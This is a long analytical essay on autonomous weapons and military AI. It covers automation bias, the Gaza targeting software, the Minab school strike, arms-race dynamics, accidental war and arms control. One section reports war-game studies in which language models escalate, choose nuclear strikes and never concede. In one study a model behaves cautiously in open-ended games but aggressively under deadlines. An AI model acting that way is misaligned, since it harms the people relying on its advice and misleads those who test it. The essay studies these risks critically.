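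The system had classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, and the crew accepted the classification. Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order made them fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

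A person had therefore given the order that released the weapon, but hadn't known the order would do that. The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the officer for not calling off the shot. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them did any damage. But there were also some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the system had mistaken one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. If it had mistaken one in 1,000, about 82 percent of its alarms would have been false.

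The board blamed the radio system used to identify friendly aircraft, poor communication between units, and operating rules that relied on automation suited to much heavier missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to act. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

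After the second loss, Patriot crews needed Air Force permission for every shot. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but no more Iraqi missiles arrived either, and getting permission could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. The Army also began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially in situations the crew had not trained for. According to New Lines Magazine, an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after it was mistaken for a Houthi missile, though both crew members survived.

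The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data, while the Patriot crews accepted false data. Telling operators either to trust the machine more or to trust it less would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

### Experiments on automation bias

In a 2022 experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

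People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was highest, at 25 percent, among people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well in practice rounds also changed their answers less often. Half the advice was correct, so these figures measure how often people deferred to advice, not how often it misled them.

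In May 2025 the researchers, joined by Laura Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to 236 cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first experiment who were of similar age and had been to university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
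| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44% | 45% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to be misled by wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain these differences, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets had volunteered and did the task three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

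The researchers interpret the last row as "algorithm aversion", an unjustified distrust of good advice. That seems doubtful, because the 516 rounds they count seem to include rounds in which the cadet had been right from the start and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice, so there were only roughly 520 easy rounds with advice in total.

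The experiment may also make review look better than it is. Real targeting software would not be wrong half the time. A 2016 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. A reviewer who has approved 99 good proposals may look less closely at the hundredth. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

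Neither study compared the three arrangements. The imaginary AI was designed to be right only half the time, so the results cannot show whether a good machine does better with or without a reviewer.

### Israel's software in Gaza

Israel has used two systems to list targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers decide on the attacks, so both are decision-support systems.

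Most of the dispute is about how carefully officers checked the results. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that an early check had found that about 10 percent of its entries were wrong, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

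Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation, think the report that review took only a few seconds is probably wrong. They attribute the results to how confident commanders required the system to be before accepting a target. If they are right, the problem was a significant human decision, because lowering the required score adds both more combatants and more civilians to the list.

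A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. One officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name, but would need about 6,200 hours, or three years of full-time work, at ten minutes a name. Israel has not published records of how long officers spent on each target or how often they refused one. Such records could resolve much of the dispute over these figures.

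### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI more extensively in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The software, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan a strike in one program. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a 20-person Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

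On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. According to Just Security, they were Tomahawks, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate, and a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. The United States had still not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) described the changes that followed.

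The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times, citing an Amnesty International analysis, reported that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school had its own website, but American target records still listed the building as part of the base.

Several people or systems could have caught the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's databases were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed checking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".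 But even a conscientious reviewer might have had little reason to doubt the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that someone with only the outdated information, and no comparison of old and new satellite images, would have seen a military site.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) reported these findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which names only AI and goes well beyond the findings the article lists. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported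 that Maven had recommended the site.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

These accounts can be reconciled. Software can recommend a school as a target because people left an old entry in a database, and people can approve it because they trust the software or have no time to check. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999, American planners using outdated maps and databases mistakenly targeted the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Reviewers had the same faulty information and missed the error, and the bombing killed three people.

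AI may have increased the number of targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can work at the same time and planners can check some targets before a war starts. But software that finds targets much faster does not equally speed up the work of finding out what a building is used for now.

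US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and begun using AI more to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This may be a good response, even to the problem of relying too much on AI. Software can quickly compare thousands of old records with recent satellite images, which is tedious work that people skip. A program that can only delay an attack until someone has looked again is also much less dangerous than one that proposes attacks.

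### When human review helps

A reviewer is most useful when they have information the machine doesn't. Carlson could judge the airliner using his own ship's sensors, but anyone reviewing the Minab target from the old file would have been checking the database against itself. More reviewers with the same file would have helped very little.

Skill and time also matter, though the evidence for them is weaker. The cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, but identifying aircraft in pictures is very different from doing so in war. The Vincennes crew had trained for their task and still misread a simple number under pressure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Army and Navy air defence, among other cases, and argues that better training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. One easy procedure is to have reviewers record their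 own judgment before they see the machine's, as the participants in the experiments did.

How well human approval works also depends on whether the reviewer can safely wait. An officer who is unsure about a building that will still be there tomorrow can wait, and a mistaken refusal delays the strike by a day. Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he waited. Human approval is therefore likely to work best for planned strikes on fixed targets, and worst for defending a ship or a base against missiles.

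### A trial that could settle more of the question

An army could compare the arrangements directly. It would need several thousand recorded scenes from past operations where later evidence showed what was there. It could add staged scenes with decoys, people surrendering and deliberately outdated records. Combatants should be as rare as they are in real surveillance, perhaps one person in 100, because reviewers may behave differently when most proposed targets are wrong.

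Researchers would then assign the same scenes at random to software alone, to officers alone, and to officers who approve or reject the software's choices. A fourth group of officers would choose the targets themselves and use software to check for reasons to stop. Some reviewers would get 20 seconds and others ten minutes, and some would see only the software's data while others also received fresh images. All reviewers should work full shifts, since boredom is part of the problem. Between rounds, an opposing team would study the results and change its disguises.

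The trial would need about 2,300 cases for each arrangement to show reliably that one attacks the wrong target in 1 percent of cases and the other in 2 percent, and more if the same officers judged many of the cases. Researchers would also have to count missed targets, because a reviewer could avoid killing civilians by rejecting every target. For proportionality, they could measure only how accurately each group forecast civilian harm and how much officers disagreed about what was excessive.

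The United States and Israel probably already have many of the recordings, as well as logs of what their reviewers approved and refused, so secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

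## Do autonomous weapons cause arms races and accidental wars?

Even an autonomous weapon that passed the most demanding test of accuracy could make the world more dangerous. It might push rival countries into an arms race or start a war that no government chose. Governments might be more willing to fight because fewer of their own soldiers would die. A handful of people might also be able to kill on a scale that used to require an army. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

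### Two kinds of race

Whether a new weapon leads to an arms race depends partly on which outcome each government prefers. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and Country A's score comes first in each pair.

In the first table, each country would most like to be the only one with the weapons.

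| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second table, each country's first choice is for nobody to have the weapons, perhaps because it fears accidents or expects any lead to be brief.

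| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The weapons are the same, but A now does best by copying B, so if B holds back, A should too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

In a stag hunt, restraint still depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that B will hold back, A scores 1 + 3*p* on average by holding back and 2 + *p* by building, so A should hold back only if *p* is more than one half. If facing an armed rival without the weapons would be a disaster, scoring −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be more than seven-eighths. Two governments that both want restraint may therefore race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

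In 2016, Sauer argued that a verifiable ban was the best outcome for everyone as long as nobody had the weapons, which describes something like a stag hunt. Robert Work's position that year also fits, because he wanted people to keep making lethal decisions but thought a rival's choices might force the United States to reconsider. The White House's 2026 promise of a lasting American advantage in AI sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. A government can be in both situations at once if it wants nobody to have robots that hunt infantry but wants its own ships to have the best automatic guns.

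### The 2015 open letter

On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, artificial intelligence researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing such weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Because the weapons would need no rare materials, they predicted, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army and eventually for terrorists and warlords. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the letter's organisers. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, he reports that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it.

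Some of their colleagues thought the letter was bad science. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) went through it almost line by line in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They found each half of the arms-race argument plausible but doubted that both could be true, because weapons that only major powers can afford to develop will not soon be as common as Kalashnikovs. Nuclear weapons, for example, set off an arms race, but only a few states acquired them.

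The two halves are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a weapon can be expensive to invent but cheap to copy. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, pointed out that a country needs ores and centrifuges to make a nuclear weapon, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which spies can steal and anyone can copy. Companies were also developing much of the hardware for civilian customers. The price of the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings had recently fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred.

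Ganascia and colleagues also doubted the signatories' forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", but the forecast has held up better than their doubts. Russell cites a United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The report's phrase "remotely engaged" leaves open whether an operator chose the targets. There is less doubt that Russia's V2U chose its own targets in 2025.

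Lastly, the critics wrongly objected that a ban already existed in the form of a ten-year moratorium the Pentagon had adopted in 2012. Directive 3000.09 in fact permitted autonomous weapons.

### What governments are buying

According to Altmann and Sauer, the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had all used them by 2017. Dozens of countries now have armed drones. Breaking Defense reports that the United States and China both plan to deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines in the Pacific.

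In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and gave the size of China's forces as the reason. Replicator had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion, or a little over 1 percent of the total.

These figures are better evidence of a race in drones than of a race to let machines choose targets. Most of the $13.4 billion was for aircraft, including ones that people fly by remote control. In Ukraine, few drones had AI guidance in 2024, and people still chose the targets for most of those that did. A treaty that required human approval for every attack would have allowed nearly all of these purchases.

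Ukraine has the clearest chain of action and reaction. Each army jammed the other's drones, so both turned to drones that could finish an attack without a signal. But this race began after the invasion, as a result of the war. No such war explains the buying in the Pacific, so the planned fleets there are better evidence for the signatories' prediction, though neither country has said how much autonomy its machines will have.

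### Machines that react to each other

An arms race could end in a war that nobody wanted. Altmann and Sauer imagined a crisis in which two countries station swarms of armed machines close together. If one swarm attacks, the other has a fraction of a second to respond before it is destroyed, so its makers must program the response beforehand. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and open fire.

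An accidental war can start even if every program works as intended. Suppose Country A's robot boats jam any vessel that comes within 500 metres, and Country B's robot boats treat jamming as the start of an attack and respond by firing. Both rules are defensive, and each navy has tested its own many times. A current then carries one of B's boats within 500 metres of one of A's. A's boat jams it, B's boat fires, and the other boats join in. The battle has been going on for a minute before an officer on either side looks at a screen.

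Similar things have happened between programs that set prices. In April 2011 a biology textbook was listed on Amazon for $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price just below a second seller's, while the second seller's program set its price about 27 percent above the first seller's. Either rule was sensible against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised the price by nearly 27 percent each time both programs ran. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

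The better-known comparison is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. A Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fear of a military equivalent, a "flash war", as common among analysts.

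The analogy helps explain how a clash might start, because it shows fast programs producing a result that none of their owners chose. It is less useful for explaining how the clash would end. A battle would be worse in some ways, because no authority can halt two navies as an exchange can halt trading, and a sinking can't be cancelled like a trade. One navy could program its own boats to cease fire for five seconds, but the other's might use those seconds to destroy them. A battle is also easier to contain in some ways, because boats run out of ammunition and reinforcements take hours to arrive. For a fight between robots to become a war, governments have to keep making decisions after the shooting stops.

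### Three nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have produced many false alarms, and people stopped all of them from leading to a launch. Three are especially well known.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack on the United States | A training scenario running on the live warning computers | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
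| 3 June 1980 | Two Soviet missiles, then many more | A faulty computer chip | The numbers kept changing, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles flying towards the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflecting off clouds | Five missiles were far too few for a surprise attack |

American forces began responding to both alarms. In 1979 fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Both alarms ended within minutes, once officers compared the warnings with what the sensors themselves were detecting.

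Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, had less evidence. The satellites were new, and the ground radars could not yet have seen a missile. He reported a malfunction to his superiors, although he later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

Altmann and Sauer conclude that human reasoning led to restraint in such cases, and that faster weapons would remove the time for it. They are right about the time, since officers had about 10 to 30 minutes before a missile could land, and a swarm would leave only seconds. The false alarms are weaker evidence that people judge better than machines. A program could have checked the warnings against radar data in 1979 and 1980, and people caused the 1979 alarm by putting a training scenario on the wrong computer. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate, because it depended on asking what an attacker would be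 trying to achieve. But other officers might have decided differently, and the crew of the Vincennes misjudged a much simpler warning under pressure.

### How small risks add up

A check that nearly always works can still fail eventually. Suppose a warning system produces *n* false alarms a year, and human checks miss each one with probability *m*. The chance that at least one gets through in *t* years is

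1 − (1 − m)ⁿᵗ

| False alarms a year | Share that checks miss | Chance of a failure in 1 year | Chance of a failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% | 39% |

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With two false alarms a year, a check that works 99.5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 years. Making the check ten times less likely to fail cuts this to about 5 percent, but the gain disappears if there are also ten times as many false alarms. Fleets of armed machines that meet every day could easily produce that many, although a mistake by one of them would do far less damage than a nuclear launch.

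The formula assumes that every alarm is equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. Suppose that one alarm in 50 comes during a crisis, when frightened officers mistake 20 percent of false alarms for real ones, and that at other times they mistake only 0.1 percent. The average is still about 0.5 percent, but four-fifths of the risk comes from the two crisis alarms the system would produce in 50 years. A long record of catching false alarms in peacetime would then be weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

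### War games with people

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems did lead to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their machines had, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. This is worrying because a country that wanted to look determined would give up some control over its weapons.

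The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down. They called the report exploratory, and it rests on a single game. People running such games have to guess how future machines would behave, so these games are better at revealing a possible path to war than at showing how likely it is.

### War games with language models

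Researchers can now let AI systems play the game themselves, and repeat it many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model playing all eight in each game. Every day the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

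They gave each action a score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up each country's scores for the day. These are the results for the neutral start, in which no country had attacked another.

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear attacks | Average daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
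| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 before safety training | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a clear overall move towards peace in any of the three situations. They kept building up their armed forces, even though they could disarm and gain political benefits for doing so. GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26, an increase of roughly 156 percent, which the paper misreports as 256 percent. The untrained version of GPT-4 once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

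The score is a poor guide to danger. GPT-4 never used violence in the neutral games, but scored more than twice as high as Llama 2, which occasionally used nuclear weapons. One reason is that GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and even military posturing adds points. The percentages of violent and nuclear actions are more informative, and they differ too much between models to be summarized as "AI escalates". Rivera and colleagues gave some of the countries conflicting goals, and described their results as an illustration, not a full assessment of the risks.

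In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. When they made its output less random, its average score fell by 48 percent. When they told it to write down ways to reduce tension before acting, the score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear attacks dropped from about six in ten games to none. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature.

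Their result shows that a few words of instruction can make a model much more peaceful. A few other words might therefore make it more aggressive, and a general who wants bold options could add them. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. If the instruction kept the peace by letting a rival win, a government might remove it.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led imaginary nuclear powers against each other and against copies of themselves. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from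 complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) understates the results, since actual use was as common as signalling by both sides. After one side took a nuclear step, even just a threat, its opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

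No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most peaceful move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which the game turned into all-out war under a rule that simulated accidents.

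GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by holding back while they advanced. With a deadline it won six of eight, and it used nuclear weapons in every deadline game. Someone who tested it only in the open-ended games would have thought it cautious. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not entirely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

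The game's design pushed towards war in several ways. Its accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and 86 percent of games had at least one. In some scenarios, the leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. The game also rewarded territory and knockout victories while no real cities were at risk, so it shared the flaw that Wiener saw in war games that count points. No people played the same crises. The nearest comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for which 107 national security experts played through a fictional clash between the United States and China. Payne reports that language models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

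"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he adds that the models already advise the people who plan strategy. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on the work at King's, likewise expects the main effect to be on how people think about escalation. This makes the missing concessions more troubling than the simulated explosions, because a president would notice advice to start a nuclear war but might not notice that a list of ten options left out every compromise.

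We can learn little from these experiments about swarms of armed boats. A language model playing a president has time to write several paragraphs before each move, while a weapon's control software may have only milliseconds and no information about politics. RAND's game is closer to that problem, although it is much smaller.

### Does safety make war easier?

If a government can fight without risking its own soldiers, it has one less reason to avoid fighting. Altmann and Sauer expected this to matter most in democracies, where voters punish leaders for casualties. They quoted Christof Heyns, who said drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" abroad.

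In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue its part in the bombing of Libya beyond the usual 60 days without Congress's approval, partly because no American troops were on the ground and the risk of American casualties was low. Most of the aircraft in that campaign had crews, so the argument does not require robots, but robots would allow presidents to make it much more often.

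Risk to soldiers can also stop a government from using force for a good cause. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and the United States pulled its troops out of Somalia within six months. When the genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, the United States refused to send troops. A government with robots to send might have intervened, though the robots would still have needed to tell killers from victims.

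Casualties don't always hold governments back. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of them. Autonomous weapons are therefore most likely to make it easier for rich democracies to start small wars against enemies who can't strike back. In a war against an equal, people would still die after the robots were destroyed.

Russell doubts that robots would spare soldiers for long even then. If countries could settle a war by having machines fight each other, he writes, they could also settle it by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when death and destruction become unbearable for at least one side. That rule is too strong, since some governments have given up after losing an expensive fleet or a province. But a country whose robots have lost can usually still send people.

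### A million small weapons

Russell thinks both sides have spent too much time on whether machines can recognise civilians. In Issues in Science and Technology he describes a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. A few people could release them all at once, because nobody has to supervise each one. He calls the result a weapon of mass destruction that is cheap, can select its victims and leaves buildings intact. An attacker could also increase the killing gradually, from ten people to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear bomb.

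In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute turned the idea into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, and showed it at the Geneva talks. The Russian ambassador replied that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

The argument depends on how much labour autonomy saves, and this saving adds most to the power of small groups. If a pilot needs ten minutes for each attack, a million attacks take about 167,000 hours. A state with 1,000 pilots, each working eight hours a day, could finish in about three weeks, so human control would not much hinder a large army. A group of 20 people working the same hours would need almost three years, which would give defenders time to find them.

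Autonomous weapons also remove the need for many people to agree to kill. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide, most of them with simple weapons. Without autonomous weapons, a ruler who wants to do something similar has to persuade or force many people to take part, and some will refuse or warn the victims. Gubrud made a related point in 1997 about automated armies that never resist an order. Losing this check on rulers seems a more serious worry than the exact size of the drone.

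Ganascia and colleagues objected that nobody had shown autonomous weapons would be better than existing ones at picking out members of an ethnic group, and that people who fight dirty wars rarely care about precision. The second point supports Russell's argument, because an attacker who does not care about mistakes can use crude software. Russell notes that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time may be good enough, especially if the attacker sends three of them.

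Nobody has yet carried out an attack close to this scale, and it would face practical problems. Tiny drones cannot fly far on their weak batteries, though larger craft could carry them closer. Nets, walls and closed windows stop many of them, and three grams of explosive does little damage to a vehicle. Police might also notice someone buying a million drones. These obstacles make an attack on a million people unlikely in the near future, but they would not prevent one on a crowded stadium.

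### When autonomy might keep the peace

Uncrewed forces can also deter an attack. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of cheap machines would sink enough ships to delay the landing. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have less reason to invade.

Large numbers can also reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Suppose an enemy has 100 missiles. It could fire ten at each of a navy's ten warships and perhaps destroy them all, so in a crisis the navy would feel pressure to shoot first. If the navy had 1,000 small robot boats instead, the same missiles could destroy only a tenth of them, so the navy could wait. Gubrud expected the opposite from machines mixed together at close range. The difference is mainly due to distance, because firing first is a greater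 advantage when forces are within seconds of each other than when they are far enough apart to survive a first strike.

The loss of a robot is also easier to forgive. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then cancelled them, saying the expected deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But governments also take more risks with uncrewed aircraft. If uncrewed patrols cause three times as many incidents, and each is half as likely to turn into a war, the risk of war still rises by half.

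A RAND wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because killing people would bring a stronger response. But allies would not necessarily see replacing crews with machines as a sign of weaker commitment.

A separate RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that a single technology usually makes a failure of deterrence possible without being its main cause. It also found that the danger was greatest when several technologies together made old problems worse. The evidence on autonomous weapons fits these conclusions fairly well. Fast autonomous weapons would matter little between two countries with no quarrel, but could matter a great deal between two that already fear a surprise attack and keep their forces close together.

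One example of automation as a safeguard comes from nuclear weapons. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could help to launch its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions and broken communications, and officers in a deep bunker then decided whether to launch. One of its developers, Valery Yarynich, argued that it made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain did not have to launch on warning and could wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But because the Soviet Union kept the system secret, it could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones.

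## Can limits be agreed, checked and enforced?

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could not deter Americans who did not know it existed. Similarly, a promise to keep people in control of weapons will lead a rival to hold back only if the rival has some reason to believe it. Governments have overcome this problem before, though not often.

### Why some bans held

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present to find out why some had worked. It concluded that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible to work. Governments want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, perhaps because it causes cruel injuries or kills indiscriminately, but military value counts most. A limit is feasible if it draws a clear line, armies can respect that line in wartime, rivals can see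 whether they do, and only a few countries have to agree.

CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, and the ban has worked well. The rule is simple, the injury is permanent, and armies have plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

The rule for submarines was also clear, but it failed. Under a 1936 agreement, a submarine had to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. But a submarine has no room for another crew and is easy to hit on the surface. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

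Fear of retaliation can restrain an army more than a treaty does. During the Second World War, the armies in Europe kept large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, because each expected the enemy to retaliate in kind. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind. Without inspections, a country can also break a ban in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then expanded its programme.

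Autonomous weapons are too varied for these criteria to give a single answer. Here is a rough assessment of four possible limits.

| Possible limit | Military cost | Clear line? | Can rivals check? | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons | Low | Yes | Hardly | Nine countries |
| Armed robot vessels keep a set distance from other navies' ships | Low | Yes | Yes, by radar | Navies that meet at sea |
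| No weapons that select people as targets | Moderate | Mostly | Sometimes, from the attacks | Nearly every army |
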